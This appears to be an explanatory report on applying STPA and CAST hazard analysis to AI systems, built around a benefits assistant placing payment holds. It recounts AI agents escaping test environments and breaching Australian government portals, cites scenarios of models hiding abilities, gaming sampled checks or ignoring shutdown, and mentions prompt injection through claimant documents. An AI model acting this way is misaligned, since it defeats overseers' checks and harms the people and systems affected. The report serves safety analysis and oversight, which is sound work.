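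Developers of models with systemic risk must also document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This gives the AI Office feedback it doesn't have to request, but early experience suggests that the feedback is incomplete. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. She said the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the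 press, and Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Those incidents happened during the developers' own tests, when the developer was also the operator and its own staff were watching the model. Incidents at a customer's customer are probably harder to report. A developer cannot pass on a wrongful hold it never hears about, however strict its duty to do so.

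The exchange also gives a rough measure of the delay in this loop. About ten weeks passed between the first requests and the follow-up questions, and in early November the AI Office was still analysing the first answers. That may be quick enough to change how a developer tests its models, but it is far too slow to correct a hold. The AI Office has begun to share some of what it learns. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of AI developments, including incidents.

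The Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, it also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the model inside them, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other AI systems. If the developer had built the benefits assistant itself, the AI Office would be responsible for both the model and the product. Because a separate integrator built it, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the product. Reports of wrongful holds would therefore go to the national authority, while the AI Office has the strongest powers over the model. Mondaq describes the two as working together on enforcement, so the national authority could alert the AI Office, but it would first have to suspect that the model was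 the cause.

The same division affects complaints from the public. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in December 2026, in connection with a new ban on AI-generated intimate images, the Commission pointed people to a complaint tool for AI systems within the AI Office's remit. The tool provides feedback that does not depend on the company concerned. The claimant in the benefits example would have to complain to the national authority instead. She would also have to know that an AI system had stopped her money, and the agency's duty under the Act to tell her does not start until December 2027.

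Two American state laws add feedback channels. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to report safety incidents to the state. It is aimed at catastrophic harm, so a stopped rent payment would be far too minor to fall under it. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit can show a regulator things that a developer would not have reported, but a model may change several times between audits. Under both laws, information goes from the developer to a government. A contract would still have to require that the agency's count of lifted holds reach the developer and that news of model updates reach the agency.

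## Finding unsafe control actions

In STPA's third step, an analyst takes each control action in the control structure, which shows who can act on what, and works out when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call a control action unsafe if it will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The context is essential because engineers would never build in a command that was always dangerous. An aircraft has to brake after landing, for example, but braking during a normal take-off can send it off the runway.

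### Four types and five parts

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it, and a hazard follows.
2. The controller gives it, and a hazard follows.
3. The controller gives an action that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the action too soon or keeps it up too long. This type applies only to actions that last, such as continuous braking.

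Leveson and Thomas describe these types as "provably complete". The claim is sound but modest, since a controller either gives an action or does not, and every fault must fall under one of the two, but an analyst can still overlook a context. Braking too weakly, or on one side only, counts as a form of the second type. The types for timing and duration are mainly useful as prompts. Early applications of STPA had no entry for an action that goes on too long. Analysts added it in 2011, after a more systematic procedure by John Thomas turned up cases they had missed.

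A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and a link to a hazard. In the benefits example, one such statement is "The assistant places a hold on a payment while the claimant qualifies [H-1]." The controller is the assistant, the type is "given", the action is the hold, and the context is that the claimant qualifies. The link is to H-1, a payment on hold while the claimant qualifies. The statement closely resembles the hazard because the assistant's command directly changes the payment's state.

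Analysts often write an outcome where the context should be, as in "The assistant places a hold, and the claimant misses her rent." The outcome explains why the hold matters, but analysts cannot turn it into a rule because it does not specify when the assistant should refrain from placing one. Analysts also often put a belief in the context, as in "The assistant places a hold when it wrongly believes that the claimant never sent a document." Leveson and Thomas require the context to describe the actual conditions. A false belief is one possible cause of the unsafe action, so including it at this stage would leave out wrongful holds with other causes.

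Leveson and Thomas would keep the statement even though a caseworker reviews the hold, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the review comes too late or misses the error. They also point out that nobody would want the assistant to place wrongful holds, however good the review is.

The analyst then inverts each statement to get a constraint on the controller. In this example, the assistant must not place a hold while the claimant qualifies. Unlike safety constraint SC-1, which applied to the whole benefits process, this one applies to a single controller, so an engineer can check whether the assistant can satisfy it.

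### Eight contexts for a hold

Thomas's procedure generates the contexts that an analyst with only the four types of unsafe control action would have to think of unaided. The analyst picks a controller and an action, lists the conditions that could make the action hazardous, and writes down every combination of their values. The analyst then considers each of the four types for each combination.

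Thomas demonstrates this with a program that opens the doors of a train. The train may be moving or stopped, it may or may not be at a platform, and there may or may not be an emergency. Opening the doors of a stopped train away from a platform is hazardous if there is no emergency, but in an emergency the passengers need a way out. Someone without the table might write down only "doors open while the train is moving".

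Suppose the analyst chooses three yes-or-no variables for the action "place a hold on a payment": whether the claimant qualifies, whether her file is complete, and whether a caseworker has reviewed it. These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. Pairing each context with the four types of unsafe control action gives 32 combinations. The table covers the 16 that concern giving or not giving the action.

| Context | Claimant qualifies | File complete | Caseworker has reviewed it | Assistant places a hold | Assistant places no hold |
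|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hazardous (H-1) | Safe |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Hazardous (H-1) | Safe |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Hazardous (H-1) | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Hazardous (H-1) | Safe |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |
| 8 | No | No | No | Safe | Hazardous (H-3) |

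Placing a hold is hazardous in the four contexts where the claimant qualifies, and not placing one is hazardous in the four where she doesn't, because the payment then goes out (H-3). The claimant whose tenancy agreement was still in the mailroom is in context 4.

Changing the second or third variable never changes an answer. An incomplete file makes a mistake more likely, and a review gives someone a chance to catch it, but holding a qualifying claimant's payment is hazardous either way. These two variables help explain why a controller errs, so they belong in the next step. Thomas advises analysts to take their variables from the hazards. H-1 and H-3 refer to nothing about the claimant beyond the first variable, so following that advice would have produced only that variable and a table with two rows.

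The extra variables expose a problem with the assistant. Thomas notes that a controller's process model must include every variable that distinguishes hazardous contexts from safe ones. The assistant can observe whether a file is complete, which doesn't change any result in the table, but it can't directly observe whether the claimant qualifies, so it cannot reliably satisfy the constraint the analyst has just written for it.

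Context tables can also show situations with no safe option. Thomas analysed a valve that shuts off steam in a nuclear power plant, using four variables that gave 16 contexts. In seven of them, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous, so somebody had to decide which was less bad. The table for the hold has no such row, because SC-1 and SC-3 conflict only when the agency does not know which row a claimant is in.

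The remaining 16 combinations concern timing and duration. In one timing example, the claimant does not qualify, but the assistant places a hold only after the night's payments have gone to the bank [H-3]. Thomas prefers a condition like this to just "too late", because an engineer can build a check for it.

For duration, the unsafe control action is a hold that stays in force after an ineligible claimant becomes eligible again [H-1], perhaps because she lost the job that had disqualified her. The hold was correct when the assistant placed it, but became hazardous when she moved from one of the last four contexts to one of the first four. A table of fixed contexts does not capture that change, so the analyst has to look for it separately.

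Leveson and Thomas would allow a different description of the same danger. If the analyst treats placing and lifting a hold as separate commands, neither has a duration, and the unsafe control action becomes "the caseworker lifts the hold too late". This description is more useful to the agency because only a caseworker can lift a hold.

Context tables grow quickly as variables are added. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 contexts, and checking each against the four types of unsafe control action gives 4,096 combinations for a single action. Thomas calls the manual procedure a brute-force approach and proposes algorithms to automate part of it, but no algorithm can account for a variable that the analysts haven't identified.

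### Actions by organisations

The same four types apply to people and organisations. For example, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 paper on systems built with machine learning, examines what happens when data scientists modify a product's language models. Its checklist covers the four types in six narrower entries: absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged and stopped early.

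The next table applies the types to two decisions around the benefits assistant.

| Type | The developer releases a model update | The agency withdraws the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The developer releases no update while the current model misreads dates on documents [H-1] | The agency keeps the assistant in use while it is stopping payments to people who qualify [H-1] |
| Given | The developer releases an update while the integrator's instructions depend on the old model's behaviour [H-1] | The agency withdraws the assistant while caseworkers are unable to do its checks [H-3] |
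| Wrong time or order | The developer releases an update before the agency has tested it on closed files [H-1, H-3] | The agency withdraws the assistant before caseworkers have a list of the holds in force [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because a release is a single event | The agency ends the withdrawal before anyone has corrected the fault [H-1] |

These contexts are harder to check than those for the hold, because the developer cannot see the integrator's instructions and so cannot tell whether a release would be hazardous at this agency. Inverting the "given" entry produces the constraint that the developer must not release an update while any customer's instructions depend on the old behaviour. With thousands of customers, the developer could never be sure of meeting this constraint, but it could meet a weaker one, such as keeping the old version available for a fixed period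 after every release. Keeping a version available has a duration, unlike the release, so the developer could end it too soon.

As with the steam valve, the agency can be left with no safe option when deciding whether to withdraw the assistant. If the assistant is placing wrongful holds and there are too few caseworkers to do its checks, keeping it leads to H-1 and withdrawing it leads to H-3. The agency could avoid this by disconnecting only the hold command and letting the assistant continue to list doubtful cases for staff. An analyst who fills in the table before the agency buys the product can make the ability to disconnect that command separately a requirement.

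### When the control action is free text

The assistant's letters are harder to analyse than its holds. Once the assistant can send letters without a caseworker, each possible letter is a control action, and there are too many to list. A letter of 20 sentences, with just two possible wordings for each, could take more than a million forms (2^20), and a language model can word each sentence in far more than two ways.

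For actions that vary in strength, such as braking, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider too little, too much and the wrong direction. This works because braking force lies on a scale. A letter can leave out a deadline or demand too many documents, but no single scale covers every letter, so the analyst has no two extremes to check.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of machine learning: a linear regression model that estimates the likelihood of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses, and a text-to-image model of the type artists use for storyboards. Their outputs are very different, since a likelihood or a dose can be too high or too low but an image cannot. The researchers concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI systems but need adapting, to different degrees, for opaque models, autonomous behaviour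 and complex outputs.

Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the teams. For the insulin program, they met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image models, they studied no particular platform and drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. An agency that uses a general-purpose model will rarely get even that much access to its developer.

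#### Analysing only tool calls and permissions

An analyst can avoid much of the problem by leaving out the text and analysing only tool calls, which are the model's requests to other programs, such as commands to place a hold or send an email. Each tool call has a name, a time and a recipient, and ordinary software can record or block it.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts. The assistant has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the medical appointment in its email to colleagues. It is allowed to make each tool call, and the harm comes from the text of the email.

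Doshi and colleagues propose a set of rules that a separate program would enforce before each call goes through. One rule keeps information out of an email if the recipient has no right to see it. The program can apply this rule without understanding the email, because it relies on labels that mark data as private and carry over to anything the assistant derives from that data. Another rule requires the assistant to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. The researchers checked the rules in a mathematical model of the assistant, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. The researchers have not yet shown that the rules work in a real assistant, where the labels could be missing or wrong.

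The benefits agency could adopt similar rules. A rule that every hold triggers a notice to the claimant would give her a chance to object, and labels would help with H-2, the exposure of case data. But a letter that understates what a claimant is owed can pass both rules, because it contains only her own data and goes to the right person. Doshi and colleagues also limit their method to assistants with a narrow task, because they consider precise safety requirements hard to state for general-purpose ones.

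#### Grouping outputs by their effect

The analyst could instead treat all letters with the same effect as one control action. At the benefits agency, the groups might include letters that tell a claimant her claim has ended, letters that ask for a document and letters that set a deadline. The analyst can then write "The assistant tells a claimant that her claim has ended while she qualifies." This statement has a controller, a type, an action and a context, but it doesn't link to any of the agency's three hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat a missing link as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the agency should add a hazard covering claimants misinformed about what they are owed.

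Grouping letters misses effects that nobody anticipated and assumes that a letter affects everyone the same way. "We have not received your tenancy agreement" may prompt one claimant to resend it and convince another that the agency has turned her down. A letter may also be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a claimant by leaving out her right to appeal. If the agency wants to block a dangerous group of letters, a person or another model has to sort each letter before it goes out, and either can make mistakes.

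The agency could make grouping easier by having the assistant fill in approved templates. A template for missing documents might have blanks for the document, the deadline and the amount at stake. The analyst can then ask whether the deadline is too early or the amount too low, just as with braking force. However, the agency would lose most of the flexible writing it might have wanted a language model for.

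#### Analysing only the controllers above the model

An analyst can also assume that the model might produce anything and study only the people and organisations that control it. Most of their decisions, such as lifting a hold or releasing an update, are easy to list. This analysis does not require predicting what the model will write, and it should remain largely valid when the developer replaces the model. But it cannot identify which letters are harmful, so it gives the integrator nothing specific to test for. It also depends on a person noticing the harm in time, but a claimant may give up her claim without contacting the agency.

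*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) analyses a system that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. The system's controllers include the model, a layer that validates its results, a gate that releases reports and an on-call engineer. The paper uses the four types of unsafe control action to identify cases such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. Engineers can check for such events without judging the quality of the model's writing. The paper also gives 21 principles for the analysis that the model writes and eight for the machinery around it.

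Free text also appears higher in the control structure, because people use it to control the model. The integrator's standing instructions are text, and changing one word in them can change which payments the assistant holds. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats everything an engineer types to a coding agent as one control action, "chat commands". It lists this action as unsafe when the engineer gives no command although the agent has strayed from its task, gives one while the agent is working normally, or gives one too early or too late. None of these cases covers a well-timed but ambiguous command.

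The agency can combine these approaches, using a context table for the hold, templates or groups for the letters, and a table of organisational decisions for everything above the assistant. A developer cannot do the same for products it has not seen.

### A demonstration inside an AI company

Mylius applied all four steps of STPA to a language-model agent inside an AI company, treating the company as the system and the internet as outside its boundary. The scenario comes from a published sketch of a safety case, so the analysis could be compared with an existing argument, although the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. The analysis identified six losses and 18 hazards, four of which appear in the paper. The demonstration follows one loss, the loss of the company's intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders.

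A table in the paper pairs four control actions with the four types of unsafe control action, and 15 of its 16 cells have an entry. Mylius chose four of these entries as a cross-section and looked for their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a software bug, while others were human, such as a mistaken assumption about a person's judgement, or organisational, such as staff who lacked the authority to enforce a decision. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed the human and organisational causes, though Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them.

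Some of the entries fit the definitions poorly. One in the "not given" column describes a command that a program gives but that has no effect. In STPA this belongs to the next step, because the controller acted correctly and the failure came afterwards. The four hazards in the paper all describe something the agent does, although a hazard should be a state of the whole system. Hazards and unsafe control actions are easy to confuse when the main danger is an agent's own behaviour. Each of the four chosen entries is linked to at least ten of the 18 hazards, so the links do little to show which hazard an entry matters for most.

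Mylius does not use context tables, so the analysis covers only the contexts that occurred to the analyst. The agent's only action in the published table is a request for files, which is a tool call. The table does not list the agent's writing as a control action. Another analyst might have chosen differently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which covers a similar setting, acknowledges that analysts with the same sources would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards. It defends this as normal for qualitative methods, which leave a record of each judgement for others to check. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, with information from its developers, to ensure the control structure is accurate.

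## Explaining how unsafe control comes about

In STPA's third step, the analyst establishes that a hold on a payment is dangerous when the claimant qualifies, but not why the assistant would place one. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for explanations, called loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas divide these into two types. In the first, a controller issues an unsafe control action or fails to issue a necessary one. In the second, the controller makes the right decision, but it is not carried out properly.

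A loss scenario has to connect its causes. An analyst who recorded only that the document was missing might conclude that claimants should post their papers earlier. The full scenario also includes the mailroom's delay, the integrator's instruction and the assistant's treatment of unscanned papers as unsent, each of which suggests a different remedy.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide beginners, who can get stuck at this step, and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Barrett and colleagues explain that the newer procedure works backwards from the hazard to its causes because an analyst who works forwards in time may miss a cause that arises at the same moment as the hazard.

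### Round the control loop

The table gives one scenario for each point in the loop at which a hold could wrongly stop a qualifying claimant's money.

| Point in the loop | Loss scenario | Requirement that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The file notes that an envelope from the claimant is waiting in the mailroom. The assistant takes this in, but its instructions call for a hold whenever a document is missing, so it places one. | The instructions must forbid a hold while post from the claimant is waiting. |
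| Process model | The tenancy agreement is in the file but names only the claimant's husband. The agency accepts such agreements, but the assistant concludes that hers is missing. | The integrator must give the assistant the agency's rules on acceptable documents and test it on files like this one. |
| Feedback | The mailroom scans the agreement into the file of another claimant with the same name. | The scanning software must check each document's reference number against the name and alert staff if they disagree. |
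| Execution | The assistant correctly orders a hold on a payment to an ineligible man. The payment system sorts payments by household and also stops his wife's, to which she is entitled. | Each hold must carry the number of a single payment, and the payment system must report which payment it stopped. |

In the execution scenario, the assistant's decision is correct and the payment system causes the harm. In the other three, the assistant places the wrongful hold, and its log entry would be the same each time (payment held, tenancy agreement missing), so the integrator could not tell from the log which of the three had occurred. A better model would probably help only in the scenario with the husband's tenancy agreement.

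A caseworker's decision can also be right but not be carried out as intended. Suppose she lifts a hold on a claimant's payment at four in the afternoon, but the payment system already sent the day's payments to the bank at three. The claimant still has no money that night. To prevent this, the agency would need a way to send a single payment outside the daily run, and the caseworker's screen would have to show whether the money had left.

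### Properties of AI behind a loss of control

Mylius applied STPA to one agent, whereas Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of prompts for the fourth step that analysts can use on different systems. Each row begins with a hazard and a control action, such as deploying an AI system or shutting it down, then classifies the loss scenario and describes its cause. The row ends with a property of AI behind that cause, such as deception or the model's awareness of its own situation. Analysts of a single system read the row from effect to cause, but Barrett and colleagues expect people who work on AI governance to start from a property and see what it could lead to.

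In some scenarios, the human controllers know they should shut a system down but leave it running because their organisation depends on it. In others, they misunderstand the system. A developer may want a model to pursue one goal but reward it during training for a slightly different one, and if the tests cannot distinguish the two goals, the difference appears only in use. Overestimating a model is also dangerous, because people may rely on it for work it cannot do.

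Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that ignores an order because obeying would breach a safety constraint. STPA normally treats failure to carry out an order as a possible cause of harm. In this case, ignoring the order prevents harm, and a controller creates the hazard by forcing the AI to obey.

The table is less precise than it looks. Its hazards are placeholders that say only that the system fails to meet some unnamed safety constraint, and its column for properties of AI includes entries that don't belong there, such as "human error". One row, about an AI that complies with its controllers only when this suits its own goals, combines two scenarios that need different remedies. The table classes the problem as controllers failing to give a shutdown command because they misunderstand the AI, but the description also fits an AI that ignores the command. Better information might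 get the controllers to act sooner, but if the AI ignores them, they need a way to cut off its power or access without its cooperation.

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table with an invented case in which a national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for a bombing. Human controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources. They can update the agent or change the terms it should flag. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

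The table listed possible causes throughout the control loop. The controllers might miscalculate the agent's error rate and make the wrong correction. A new keyword might change how the agent treats other messages. An update might wait for approval while suspects switch to new code words. Training might have made the agent value privacy so highly that it avoids flags that would identify someone. The agent might also predict which chats the controllers will sample and behave well only in those.

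The last possibility would make a weak check useless. Suppose the agent has missed ten threats, each in a different chat, and the controllers read a random 1% of the unflagged chats. Their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or a little under 10%. If the agent can predict the sample, that chance falls to zero, and the controllers' results look excellent. Comparing the flags with other sources is a stronger check because the agent did not produce those sources.

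Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, but they wrote both the table and the case, so an outside team's attempt would be better evidence. They also list only one loss, which leaves out people the agent wrongly flags. They discuss false alarms, but an analysis that counted only bombings as losses would favour flagging almost everyone.

The detailed analysis excludes regulatory layers, AI that acts as a controller or assists one, interactions among several AI agents, malicious people, and the design and training of the system. At the benefits agency, the table would work for analysing how a caseworker corrects the assistant's drafts, but not for analysing the assistant's own decision to stop a payment.

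### Beliefs that no specification records

Nobody can inspect the assistant's process model the way an engineer can inspect a thermostat's. Barrett and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering only human controllers' process models. An analyst at the benefits agency cannot avoid it, because the assistant decides whether to place holds. The integrator can ask the assistant why it placed a hold, but the answer is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the decision.

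The analyst can still test how the decision depends on the file. Suppose she takes 200 closed files that each lack a document and adds a note to a copy of each, saying that an unopened envelope has arrived from the claimant. If the assistant places 150 holds without the note, then 145 holds with it would mean the note has little effect, and 10 would mean it has a large one. The result describes how the assistant behaves on those files, and a differently worded note might change it.

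The analyst should therefore treat "the assistant mistakes unscanned post for unsent post" as a hypothesis and look for a requirement that works even if the hypothesis is wrong. An ordinary program that prevents holds while post is waiting to be scanned would be enough. But this works only for facts that an ordinary program can check, and deciding whether a husband's tenancy agreement counts requires some understanding of the document.

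### Updates that leave controllers behind

Human controllers' beliefs can also become outdated. After six months, a caseworker has learned that the assistant reads dates well but often gets shared tenancies wrong, so she checks the tenancies and trusts the dates. The developer then releases a model that handles tenancies well but sometimes confuses the day with the month, and she continues to check the tenancies and trust the dates.

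The new model could make fewer mistakes overall and still do more harm. Suppose the old one made 20 mistakes a month, 15 about tenancies and 5 about dates. The caseworker caught all the tenancy mistakes and none of the date mistakes, so 5 got through. The new model makes 12 mistakes, 2 about tenancies and 10 about dates. If the caseworker still catches only the tenancy mistakes, 10 get through. A developer who measured only the model's accuracy would report an improvement.

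Barrett and colleagues include model updates and learning during use among the causes of an inadequate process model. A process model can also become outdated without any change to the AI, for example when suspects adopt new coded language. For the first two weeks after each update, the agency could have caseworkers read a random sample of files in full, even if they have learned to trust the AI. The analyst could also record which version of the AI each loss scenario describes, so that staff know which scenarios to test again.

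### Behaviour that changes under test

If an agency tests 300 files and finds no wrongful holds, it can normally say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. This assumes that the test files resemble future ones and that the assistant treats both the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for recent language models. Researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to recognise a test. How much this distorts results is uncertain, partly because a model may recognise a test without its output showing it.

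If the agency tests the assistant on closed files, the old dates and the lack of confirmation from the disconnected hold command are both clues that this is a test. Either could affect the assistant's behaviour, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Barrett and colleagues also describe more serious scenarios, in which a model conceals its abilities during testing or behaves as intended until it is unlikely to be caught. They offer these as possibilities for an analyst to consider, without estimating how likely they are.

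STPA already covers late and faulty feedback. But a broken gauge normally stays broken during an inspection, so the inspector can find the fault. If a model behaves well only during inspections, more inspections of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

The agency can make a test more like real work by running a new model on the day's live files and sending its proposed holds to a caseworker instead of the payment system. It can also keep counting wrongful holds after release. Limits on what the assistant can do, such as a maximum number of holds per day, are safer still because they work even if the test results were misleading.

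### Systems that nobody can control

Barrett and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own approach. If an AI were so capable that nobody could control it, no effective control structure could exist, so modelling one might have little value. They reply that modelling could still warn designers not to build such a system. They leave open whether the framework can describe every way of losing control of very advanced AI, and acknowledge that there is no evidence yet about such systems.

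The reply works only if the analysis can show when control is impossible. An analyst can draw an arrow labelled "shut down" from a person to any AI, whether or not the command would work. Designers would have to show, for each arrow, that the controller can observe the AI's state and affect it in time. Designers who overestimate their controls may still produce a reassuring diagram, and evidence that the controls don't work would be hardest to get for the most capable systems.

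Barrett and colleagues also compare an AI more intelligent than its controllers to a large organisation. A chief executive controls thousands of people who together are far more intelligent than she is, and analysts have applied STPA to such organisations. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ from people in speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. Employees also disagree with one another, and some report wrongdoing, whereas copies of one model may share the same faults.

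### Deliberate adversaries

Most STPA scenarios concern harm that nobody intended. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed STPA-Sec to extend the method to security, and a guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, includes a security analysis as an optional addition. The analyst can keep the same losses, because a claimant whose money stops cannot pay her rent, whether the cause was a slow mailroom or a forged letter. At each point in the control loop, the analyst also asks whether someone could cause the failure on purpose, for instance by falsifying feedback or giving an order in a controller's name.

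At the benefits agency, a claimant's former partner could send a letter in her name to say she has moved away. The assistant would conclude that she no longer qualifies and place a hold. To prevent this, the agency would have to confirm the move with her, using contact details it already holds, before the hold took effect. A dishonest claimant could also submit a document containing instructions to the assistant to treat his file as complete. The integrator should not rely on the assistant to ignore such text, so an ordinary program would have to check the file against the list of required papers.

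An adversary can also deliberately create a combination of conditions that would rarely occur by chance. The English chemical reactor overheated because a gearbox signal happened to arrive just after the computer had let in the catalyst. An attacker able to send a false signal could have timed it to arrive at that moment.

### How safe systems drift towards risk

Good controls can weaken over time even without an adversary, often through the complacency that one of the Dutch interviewees described. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on Leveson, add that controllers' process models become outdated as the process changes, and that weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes several at once.

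Suppose the assistant places 400 holds a month, of which 8 are wrongful. At first, caseworkers review every hold and find all 8. To save time, the managers then have them review only one in four. The caseworkers find about 2, and the other 6 claimants go without their money. The number of errors in the monthly report falls from 8 to 2, so the managers may think the assistant has improved and cut reviews again. If the report gave errors as a share of the holds reviewed, it would show about 2% in both months.

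Barrett and colleagues warn that governments may make a similar mistake by relaxing a safety rule after a quiet period that was due to luck. They recommend regular audits of the controls and a review of planned changes, so that an organisation can notice a weakness before an accident. After an accident, fixing only what triggered it leaves the other weaknesses in place.

### The same questions after an accident

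Investigators use CAST to find what inadequate control caused an accident, according to Sassofia's training slides, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis STPA* (2024). The investigator identifies the loss and the hazard, then draws the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, the investigator establishes its responsibilities, actions, beliefs and feedback. The investigator also asks why each decision made sense to the person who made it, because calling it a mistake would not explain why a competent person made it.

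In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. The portal provides statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologised. Applying CAST's questions to the public accounts of the incident illustrates the method, but it is not an official inquiry.

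Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages the government gave parliament in November. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
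| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The hazard was that an AI agent could open files its operator had no right to see. The direct harm appears to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

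#### OpenAI

The agent was researching medical spending and could act on outside websites, but no effective constraint stopped it from opening files without permission. It used an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI's staff may have assumed that a model with no outside users needed fewer safeguards. If so, they overlooked the owners of the websites the agent could visit. A CAST investigator would ask who gave the agent access to the live internet and what they expected it to do there.

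OpenAI had records of the agent's activity but learned of the breach only in August. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company found it in a review that began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The feedback had existed since June, but no controller used it until another accident prompted a search. By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. To act sooner, it would have needed an alert during the run, for example when an agent persisted after a website refused it.

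OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the incident before it told Services Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline with much less information. The delay also did not produce a reliable account. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public* reports that OpenAI later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

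#### The Australian government

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it about 35 hours later in a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating was reasonable for the harm to the portal, but not for the wider importance of an AI agent breaking into a government system. Services Australia had still not contacted the country's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, because its security team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

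Services Australia did not detect the intrusion on its own, and Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems missed it. Drift is one possible explanation. The portal was dated and held no sensitive personal data, so replacing it may never have seemed urgent. An investigator would ask whether anyone had proposed replacing it before June, and what had happened to the proposal.

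The government's first account was also incomplete. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to move to a newer platform. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, so the move addresses only a small part of the problem. Services Australia was not a customer for this agent and had no contract through which to control it. Any agency with a website now has to treat other organisations' AI agents as part of its environment, even if it uses no AI itself.

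#### Lawmakers

A constraint was also missing at the level above both organisations. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify those affected, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The recommendations ask officials to consider reporting requirements but do not themselves create a duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although Albanese described reporting as mandatory under them. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

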